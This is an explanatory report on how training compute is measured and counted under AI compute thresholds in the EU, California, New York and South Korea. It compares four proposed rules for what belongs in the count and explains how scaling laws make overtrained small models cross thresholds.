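# Training Compute That Adds Little Capability and How Regulation Counts It

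## How training compute is measured and which laws rely on it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and South Korea use it to decide which models call for extra duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting accidents. Each has set a compute threshold, the number of operations above which these duties apply. The thresholds rely on the fact that models trained with more compute are generally more capable. However, some of the computation behind a modern model adds little to its capabilities, and some of that computation still counts toward the total. A law can therefore regulate a model that lacks the capabilities its threshold is meant to identify, a problem called over-inclusion.

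### What a FLOP is

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The similar term "FLOP/s" means operations per second, which is a speed. Because the totals are so large, they are written as powers of ten, and raising the exponent by one means ten times as much compute.

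*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), illustrates the scale of training compute with the cluster Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from 2024. The cluster had 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a top speed of close to 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, it would need about 18 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and about six months to reach 10^26.

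A language model starts as a network of adjustable numbers, often billions, called parameters. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network a vast amount of text, split into words or parts of words called tokens, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the network's predictions of the next token. Most of the model's general ability comes from this stage. In post-training, the developer then refines the model using methods such as fine-tuning on examples of good answers or reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and learns from the scores.

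Pre-training has usually taken most of the training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers used only about 1% as much compute as pre-training it. But they estimate that post-training took roughly 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and say they would not have predicted such a shift a year earlier.

### Why lawmakers count operations

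The European Commission, the EU's executive, chose training compute as a proxy for capabilities under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It explains why in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025. The Commission considered listing the dangerous capabilities instead, but thought a precise list unworkable because the models can do so many things. It calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one for now. Compute is appealing partly because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into a single figure that providers can calculate fairly easily.

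Training compute is also useful to regulators because developers know the rough total well before anyone can test the finished model, since they have to reserve chips and decide the size of a run before starting it. The European Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold, even if training is still under way.

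Outsiders can also roughly check a training compute figure. Cloud companies hold records of the workloads on their chips, and a regulator could use them to estimate the size of a training run without seeing the model or its data. Erben and colleagues see this as an advantage, though they say it is unclear whether the AI Act gives anyone the legal authority to demand such records. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also exempts most small firms and universities.

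The evidence that compute tracks capability is strongest for pre-training. Across 231 language models, those trained with more compute made smaller errors in predicting the next token, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. The link is weaker after pre-training. Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates only weakly with scores averaged over many tasks and does not reliably predict the score on any single task. In one case they cite, a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a test of school mathematics after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. The same amount of compute can therefore add different amounts of capability, and a developer could use a great deal of it for little gain.

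The relationship between compute and capability also changes over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP today can do more than one trained with the same amount a few years ago. A fixed threshold is therefore a better guide to how a model ranks within its own generation than to whether it has any particular skill.

### Two ways to estimate the total

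Developers can estimate training compute from the design of the model or from the hardware, and the Commission accepts either.

The design method starts from what happens to a single token. When the network makes its prediction (the forward pass), it performs about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass) costs about twice as much, or four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

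C ≈ 6 · N · D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission works through eight unnamed models. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so:

C ≈ 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

D counts every token the model processes, including repeats. Model G in the same annex was trained for 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, and the Commission counts this as about 10 trillion tokens. The formula gives the last pass as much weight as the first, regardless of how much the model learned from each.

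A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token, so Erben and colleagues count only the active parameters when they apply the shortcut. The formula also leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text. This hardly matters for Llama 3.1 405B, because the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

The hardware method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

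C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. They spend much of their time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish, and Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as typical for language models. The European Commission applies the method to Model B, an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. That is 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. With a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations a second and a utilisation of 50%:

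C ≈ (7.2 × 10^8) × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission rounds this to 10^23. The 50% is an assumption. At 30%, the same run would come to about 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, below the lowest threshold in the EU's rules.

The hardware method uses chip records, which cover everything the machines did, however unusual the training technique, but don't show which operations improved the model. With the design method, a developer can assign each operation to a step of training, but a regulator who wants to check the result needs the architecture and the size of the dataset, which companies tend to guard more closely than their chip usage. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation, mainly because it is simple and keeps those details private. They accept that it doesn't suit a rule that treats some kinds of computation differently.

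### How far the estimates can miss

Both formulas give approximations. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail for both, and the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Some pairs differed by much more (the standard deviation was 0.68). They propose requiring developers to report both figures and using the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. For a typical pair, the mean is within about 20% of either estimate.

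The European Commission lets providers use any method, as long as they document their assumptions and believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A provider could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP, have used 1.04 × 10^25, and still be within the margin. The average gap between the methods is also wider than this margin. The same run might measure 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP by one formula and 1.05 × 10^25 by the other, which fall on opposite sides of the EU's upper threshold.

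Erben and colleagues argue that mistaking a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for one of 4 × 10^25 matters little, because thresholds are set a factor of ten apart. That seems right for most models, but not for those whose total is close to a threshold. Measurement error can raise or lower a count, whereas computation that adds no capability can only raise it.

### The lines and what they trigger

The lower of the EU's two thresholds helps determine whether something is a "general-purpose AI model". The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can either produce language or turn text into images or video. Its provider must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source releases. The Commission based the threshold on commercial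 models with around a billion parameters, which had used between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The threshold is only an indication, and a model's actual abilities override it, so a model that can only transcribe speech is outside the rules even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train.

The AI Act's upper threshold is 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and so poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. A provider can challenge the presumption with benchmark results or other evidence that its model is not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof, and the duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate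 a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them, including with fines, began on 2 August 2026, and providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission bases its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines, but the guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

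California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers general models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026. Certain developers of such models must publish a risk management framework, explain how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and report certain safety incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Legislators seem to have worried more about covering too few models than too many. The act's findings, in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), say that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic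 risk in the future and may then need further legislation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has the same 10^26 threshold. The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Large developers can already register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

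The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, has two tiers of duties. Every developer of a model above the threshold must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of the models. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. These larger developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

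New York's bill defines a frontier model partly by the number of operations used to train it, and has no procedure for arguing that a model is less capable than would be expected from that number. The revenue test exempts small companies from the heavier duties, but a high-revenue company that trains a weak model with a lot of compute must still meet them.

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. In its legislative notice for the decree, the science ministry set the threshold for "high-performance AI" at 10^26 cumulative FLOP, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Operators of such systems may have to draw up a risk management plan and protect users throughout the system's life. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which the American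 Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's and New York's. The Illinois law takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

| Line | Law | What the number does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU AI Act, Commission guidelines | Indicates a general-purpose model, unless its abilities are narrow | 2 August 2025 |
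| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can contest | 2 August 2025 (enforcement from 2 August 2026) |
| 10^26 operations | California, SB 53 | Forms part of the definition of a frontier model | 1 January 2026 |
| 10^26 operations | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Forms part of the definition of a frontier model | 1 January 2027 |
| 10^26 FLOP | South Korea, AI Basic Act and decree | Marks "high-performance AI" | 22 January 2026 |

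At 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, Llama 3.1 405B is above both EU thresholds and well below the 10^26 threshold in California, New York and South Korea. A little wasted computation would not change which of these thresholds it exceeds, but it easily could for a model at 9 × 10^24 or 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

### How a count can outrun capability

Which of the following matter in practice depends on what each law includes in the total.

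- **Overtraining:** A developer who wants a model that is cheap to run can train a small one on far more data than would be the best use of the compute, and each extra operation then improves it less than it would have improved a larger model.
- **Failed and restarted runs:** When a run crashes or goes wrong, the developer may have to repeat work that left nothing behind in the model.
- **Ablations and discarded branches:** Developers run trials that change one ingredient to see what it contributes, and they train whole versions that they later abandon, so they learn something while the released model inherits none of the weights.
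- **Synthetic data:** A developer can have an AI model write large amounts of training text and then throw most of it away.
- **Distillation:** A small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher, and a count that took in the teacher's own training could dwarf anything the student can do.
- **Rollouts:** In reinforcement learning a model makes a great many attempts at its tasks, and it may learn next to nothing from those it always gets right or always gets wrong.
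- **Accumulation:** The compute for successive updates piles up over a model's life, and merging two models can add their totals together without adding up their abilities.

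## Four answers to what belongs in the count

A compute threshold needs a rule about which operations count toward it, and four such rules are now in use or under discussion. The European Commission counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues would count only work that changed the final model's weights (the trained values of its parameters) or produced training inputs that depended on the model's state at the time. *Measuring Training Compute*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, recommends leaving out work whose information is not explicitly in the final model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) has the broadest rule and would count nearly all the compute a project used.

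The choice of test can decide whether a law covers a model. Suppose a developer spends the following on a new one:

| Work | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training the released model | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| Weight updates in post-training | 0.4 × 10^24 |
| Rollouts (the model's own attempts at tasks) in reinforcement learning | 0.6 × 10^24 |
| Writing private synthetic data with an openly available model | 1.5 × 10^24 |
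| Ablations and discarded branches | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Safety evaluations | 0.2 × 10^24 |

The total is 1.37 × 10^25 FLOP, of which pre-training used 8 × 10^24. The EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 FLOP, lies between the two.

### Compute that contributed to capabilities

The article of the AI Act that sets this threshold refers only to the cumulative amount of computation used for training. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, adds that the total includes computation used for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

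In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission sets a general rule that providers should include all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", in particular anything that directly contributes to updating the parameters. The Commission gives examples of what to include and what to leave out rather than a complete list, because training methods are too varied and change too quickly. It says the list of exclusions may change.

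The reasoning starts from the threshold's legal role, which is to trigger a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. Capabilities can come from several kinds of work, and new kinds keep appearing. A rule that counts work by what it contributed to the model should therefore last longer than one that lists techniques.

However, the recital applies based on what the developer intended, while the general rule depends on what the work achieved. If a developer launches a run to improve its model and the run fails, the compute fits the recital's wording but arguably not the rule's.

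Taken literally, the rule would also cover more than the Commission wants. An experiment that leads to a better training method contributes to the capabilities of the model that uses it. The Commission therefore exempts compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans". It also exempts the training of teacher models for distillation and purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations. Roughly, compute counts if its product reaches the model as weights or data rather than through what researchers learned. The exception for teachers doesn't fit, since a teacher's training reaches the student as data, through the teacher's outputs.

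The imaginary developer has to include pre-training, weight updates, rollouts and synthetic data. That makes 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold.

For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, the Commission defines training compute more narrowly, as only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Suppose a small model took 9 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and its developer used another 5 × 10^22 to generate private synthetic data. The cumulative total is 1.4 × 10^23, but only the 9 × 10^22 counts, so the model stays below the threshold.

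The Commission doesn't explain why it uses two definitions, but other parts of the guidelines suggest reasons. It wanted the lower criterion to be simple because many small developers have to check whether they meet it. Also, for six of the eight models on which it based the number, it estimated compute with the formula C ≈ 6 · N · D, which covers only the training passes. A broader count for new models would not have been comparable with those estimates.

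### Compute that belongs to one model

Erben and colleagues begin by presuming that computation counts, and then apply two questions to any technique whose status is in doubt:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs specific to this model, which depend on the model's current state?

If the answer to either is yes, the compute counts. Otherwise it doesn't.

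The second question is about models that produce their own training material as they learn. Erben and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that became superhuman at the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, the program searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP. Learning from the move took only about 10^11 FLOP, so a count of weight updates alone would have missed more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues count the search because the resulting board positions suited the program's level of play at that moment and would have been much less useful for training a different program.

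Their other example, Tülu 405B from the research institute AllenAI, has both kinds of computation within a single stage of training. The developers collected answers to a set of prompts from several models and had another model grade them. They then trained Tülu on pairs of better and worse answers. Anyone could reuse the prompts, answers and grades to train a different model, so the compute behind them doesn't count. But the method also needs the probability that an earlier version of Tülu assigned to each answer. Those figures are of no use for other models, so calculating them does count. Calculating the probabilities adds two operations per parameter per token to the six for training. With 405 billion parameters and about 150 million tokens:

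C ≈ (6 + 2) × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^8) ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

This is tiny next to the roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP for the whole model, though the stage raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Tracking every such step would take a lot of work and change the total little. Erben and colleagues would therefore let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20% of the compute, unless the regulator asks for it. They chose 20% because the measurements are uncertain by about that much. The allowance could still matter near a threshold. If developers may also leave these operations out of the total, a model that took 1.24 × 10^25 FLOP could be counted as just below 10^25.

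The case for this test is that a threshold should pick out the most advanced models, perhaps the top 10 to 20, and computation that anyone could reuse doesn't set one model apart. Regulators don't count the effort behind human-written text, and an auditor often can't tell whether a dataset contains AI-written text or which model wrote it. The test therefore counts only the computation specific to one model, which the developer can trace.

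Erben and colleagues' test handles reusable data poorly. Competitors can't use a dataset that its developer keeps private, even if it would be useful to them. For example, the small model that improved so much at school mathematics with little extra training learned from high-quality synthetic data. The test would count the compute used to fine-tune the model but not the compute used to produce the data. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the things to include, so the EU could hardly adopt their test unchanged.

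Erben and colleagues describe everything that passes their test as "directly contributing to parameter updates", including AlphaGo Zero's search. The European Commission uses the same phrase for its narrow count at 10^23 FLOP, but does not say whether it intends the same broad meaning.

For the imaginary developer, this test includes pre-training, weight updates and rollouts, but not the synthetic data. The total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold.

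### Information in the final model

The Frontier Model Forum wants safety measures to be proportionate to what a model can do. It treats training compute as a temporary stand-in for capability and suggests using it as one of several triggers for testing models more directly. Its test for what belongs in the count comes from its recommendation that developers leave out discarded versions and branches, because information from them is "not explicitly included in the final model".

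The word "explicitly" excludes some compute that influences the final model. For example, a developer might train two versions on different mixtures of data, discard the worse one and use the findings to train the final model. None of the discarded version's weights survive, and the Forum treats its influence as too indirect to count.

The Forum also recommends leaving out recomputation, in which a developer saves memory by calculating some intermediate results twice instead of storing them. In the extreme case, the developer repeats the whole forward pass, which adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six, an increase of a third. With more memory, the developer could have trained the same model without the repetition. The European Commission also excludes recomputation.

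Most of the Forum's other recommendations are practical:

- Operations count equally whatever their numerical precision.
- Developers can use either the design method or the hardware method.
- Approximations are acceptable if together they change the total by less than 5%.
- Separately trained models count as one model only if the developer has also trained them together, so a chatbot and an independent safety filter are two models.
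- If several variants of one model exceed a threshold, the developer should have to report only the best of them in a given period, such as six months.

The brief doesn't discuss synthetic data, distillation or rollouts, and its test doesn't settle whether they count. Text that a model learns from affects its weights, but it's hard to say whether the computation that produced the text is "explicitly" in them. The hypothetical developer's total could be between 8.4 × 10^24 and 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on how one reads the test.

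The companies behind the Forum are subject to the thresholds, so a narrower count is in their interest. But Erben and colleagues, writing for the Commission's science service, reached the same conclusion as the Forum about discarded branches. They compare such experiments to earlier published research, which benefits every new model but whose compute no one counts toward that model's total.

### Everything the project spent

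Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned about developers gaming the count. When a law's duties depend on total compute, developers have a reason to keep the total low, and they can organise their work to move compute into whatever categories the rules leave out. Casper and colleagues therefore want to count everything "upstream of the final AI system", including experiments, abandoned runs and data generation as well as the training of the released model. They criticise both the Forum's and the Commission's approaches.

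They make two main exemptions. The first is for open resources, because a developer that downloads a public dataset didn't pay for the compute that produced it and may have no way to find out how much was used. The second is for work done only to reduce risk, because counting safety work would give developers a reason to do less of it.

The imaginary developer would count everything except the safety evaluations, for a total of 1.35 × 10^25 FLOP. The compute used to train the open model is exempt, but the developer must count the compute it used to run that model.

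Erben and colleagues argue against exempting safety training because it is often hard to separate from capability training and because safety techniques can themselves make a model more capable. For example, a developer may use the same human feedback to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests and to follow instructions better. Casper and colleagues partly avoid this problem by exempting only work done solely for safety, but someone would have to check that it has no other purpose. The exemption makes little difference for evaluations, which the Commission already leaves out and which would also be left out under Erben and colleagues' two questions, so the disagreement is about safety work that changes the weights.

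If the exemption for open resources covers open models as well as open data, a developer could start from a powerful public model, add a little training and report a very small total. The European Commission avoids this by requiring providers to include the compute used to produce any existing weights they build on, though it exempts the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data.

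### What California and New York count

The American threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" comes from an executive order on AI that President Biden issued in October 2023. The order required developers to report on models above the threshold but didn't explain which operations to count. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Under California's SB 53, the compute total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025, an archive copy of the act). New York's amended RAISE Act has the same clause, as printed in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reads the California clause as a cumulative total.

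The clause makes clear that post-training counts, but it leaves most other questions open. "The original training run" is singular, which suggests the run that produced the model rather than the trials and failures before it. But the clause lists what the total must include without saying that nothing else counts. A regulator could therefore argue that a model was also "trained using" the computing power that generated its data. The narrower reading seems more natural. Unlike the EU's recital, the clause doesn't mention synthetic data.

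Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data could put a developer over a regulatory threshold. If the imaginary developer's figures were all ten times larger, pre-training, weight updates and rollouts would total 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold. Including the synthetic data would raise the total to 1.05 × 10^26, which is above it.

Both laws also define a "frontier developer", and for this definition they count only the compute that a person or company has itself used or intends to use. A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model therefore doesn't become a frontier developer by inheriting the original total. But a developer can fall under the law as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26.

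Official guidance in California has not clarified what belongs in the count. The California Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It took public comments until June 2026, but its page on the review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, repeats the counting clause without explaining it. The state's list of agency reports, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing as of August 2026.

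The department's report can only make recommendations to the legislature. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators removed that power in response to opposition, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

New York has more room to clarify what belongs in the total, because amendments to its RAISE Act created an office within the Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules to implement the law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025, she complained that it placed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments that followed brought the law closer to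 California's, including its unexplained counting clause.

Hochul announced that office's first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The duties EconoTimes describes, registering large developers and overseeing incident reports, do not include deciding how to count operations. From 2028 the office must also publish an annual report that includes any changes to the law it recommends.

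### What the count is for

The best test depends on whether the count should predict capability, resist gaming or identify well-resourced developers.

Counting everything is a flawed way to predict capability, because identical models can have different totals. Suppose one developer used 3 × 10^24 FLOP on experiments to find a good training method, and another read about the method in a paper and released an identical model. Under Casper and colleagues' test, the first model's total is 3 × 10^24 FLOP higher. The other three tests give both models the same total. But none of the four accounts for how much capability an operation added, so if a developer trains a small model for far longer than is efficient, every operation still counts in full.

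Narrower tests are easier to game. A developer could train a very large model, use it to generate training data for a smaller one, and release only the smaller one. Under Erben and colleagues' test, neither training the large model nor generating the data would count, as long as other models could use the data too. The European Commission would count generating the data but not training the large model, and Casper and colleagues would count both.

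Erben and colleagues reply that nobody knows how to measure how much of the large model's training contributed to the small model's abilities. Counting all of that compute could greatly overstate what the small model can do. They also object to treating a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys the same data elsewhere. They suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute, to catch developers that exploit the rules. As another safeguard, the Commission can designate models below the threshold. In California and New York, the large model may itself be a frontier model even if the developer never releases it, because the definition depends on training.

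These replies shrink the loophole but don't close it. Performance tests require an existing model, so relying on them loses the early warning that a compute threshold offers. Erben and colleagues accept that any fixed definition gives developers a reason to satisfy its wording while defeating its purpose.

Counting everything also has side effects. A developer that runs careful small trials before a big run would report more compute than one that attempts the big run without them. Erben and colleagues warn that thresholds already pressure developers to avoid research that uses a lot of compute now but could bring benefits later. It's also unclear how to count an experiment that helps five models. Adding all of its compute to each model's total would count it five times, and dividing the compute among them would give developers a new way to lower their totals.

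The developer's resources are a weak reason to count more compute in California, New York or the EU. The broad count is the best at identifying developers with a lot of money, because it comes closest to what they spent, but California and New York already use a revenue test for this. New York's amendments replaced a test based on compute with the revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The EU has no revenue test for systemic risk, but its threshold is supposed to indicate capabilities, not wealth.

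Practical considerations also favor different counts. According to the text in AGORA, California's Department of Technology must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law applies, how simple the question is and whether outsiders can check the answer. A narrow count lets a developer tell earlier, since it plans its main run in advance but may not know how many experiments it will need. Outsiders can more easily check a broad count against chip records, though Casper and colleagues' exemptions would require someone to sort the work by purpose.

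The Commission's test seems the best of the four for a law meant to identify capable models, though it leaves a lot to the provider's judgement. Erben and colleagues' test is more precise and gives the same answer in most cases, with private synthetic data the main exception. In the table, "yes" means the compute counts and "unclear" means the test's wording doesn't settle whether it does. Some answers apply a test's general principle to a practice that its proponents don't discuss by name.

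| Practice | European Commission (at 10^25) | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Failed runs | Unclear | No | No | Yes |
| Ablations | No | No | No | Yes |
| Discarded branches | No | No | No | Yes |
| Generating private, reusable synthetic data | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Training a private teacher model | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
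| Rollouts | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Earlier training of an updated model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training of models later merged | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Training only to reduce risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safety evaluations | No | No | No | No |

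## Small models trained far beyond the compute-optimal point

All four tests count overtraining in full, so a small model can exceed a threshold because its developer trained it on a very large amount of text. Model C, an unnamed model in the European Commission's annex, has only 0.6 billion parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. That took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23. Model A, with 3.8 billion parameters, took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP and is below the threshold. Yet the standard formula for how language models improve with size and data predicts that Model A performs better. The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much of any model's count comes from overtraining.

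### How loss depends on size and data

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 10%, and a loss of 2.0 to about 13.5%.

Much of the work on balancing size against data goes back to Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

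L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for limited training. The constants E, A, B, α and β come from the fit. Because the two penalties are separate, extra data can shrink only the third term, so a small model keeps its size penalty however long it trains.

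For a fixed amount of compute, C ≈ 6 · N · D, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Raising N by 1% lowers the size penalty by about α%, and the matching cut in D raises the data penalty by about β%. At the best split these two changes cancel out:

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

The fitted values of α and β are close, so the two penalties are nearly equal at the optimum. A developer with more compute should therefore increase model size and training data in about the same proportion. In practice this means about 20 tokens per parameter.

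Hoffmann and colleagues tested the result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, had been trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same compute. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks.

The published constants turned out to be wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the paper's charts and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had then rounded the constants too much. The original constants implied an optimum of around 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted both the paper's other two methods and the way its team had trained Chinchilla. The new fit gives around 20:

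L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

These constants are uncertain too. The standard error of B is 1,293, more than half its value, though the exponents are known to within about 0.02.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) subjected the original method and results to various perturbations and found the rule of thumb robust. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. The rule does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards.

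### Why developers train past the optimum

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. If a developer expects people to use a model heavily, it can save compute overall by training a smaller model for longer. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, add this cost to the formula. They fix the loss the developer wants and then minimise

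6 · N · D + 2 · N · T

where T is the number of tokens the model will process over its working life. When T is small compared with D, the answer is close to Chinchilla's. As T grows, the best model gets smaller and trains on more data.

Suppose a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expects users to run 2 trillion tokens through it. Sardana and colleagues calculate that a 7-billion-parameter model trained for longer would save 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, or 17% of the lifetime total. If the developer wants 30-billion-parameter quality and expects 10 trillion tokens of use, a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the data would save 28%. These calculations use the original constants. The corrected ones would change the exact figures, but a smaller model trained for longer would still save compute. Villalobos and Atkinson described the same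 trade-off in 2023, but according to Sardana and colleagues, they showed the shift for only one level of demand.

The case for small models is stronger when measured in money than in FLOP. Chips generate text slowly because a model has to produce each token before starting the next. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips reach 50% of their peak speed in training but only 1% when generating. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 2 trillion tokens of use, choosing its size without counting inference uses only 1.3% more compute than the FLOP-optimal choice, but costs 36% more than the cheapest option. Small models also fit on devices with little memory.

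Developers have trained small models far beyond the compute-optimal point. Meta trained Llama 2 7B, released in 2023, on 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 300 per parameter. For Llama 3 8B, released a year later, it used 15 trillion, or almost 1,900 per parameter. Model C's developer used 60,000 tokens per parameter.

Newer work gives a further reason to overtrain. A user can ask a model to attempt a problem many times, and for the same cost a smaller model can make more attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

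pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of success per attempt, 27 independent attempts give it a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) optimised the number of parameters (N), training tokens (D) and attempts (k) together, with separate budgets for training and inference. They fitted their formulas to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Whether they modelled loss or accuracy, the optimum shifted to heavily overtrained models.

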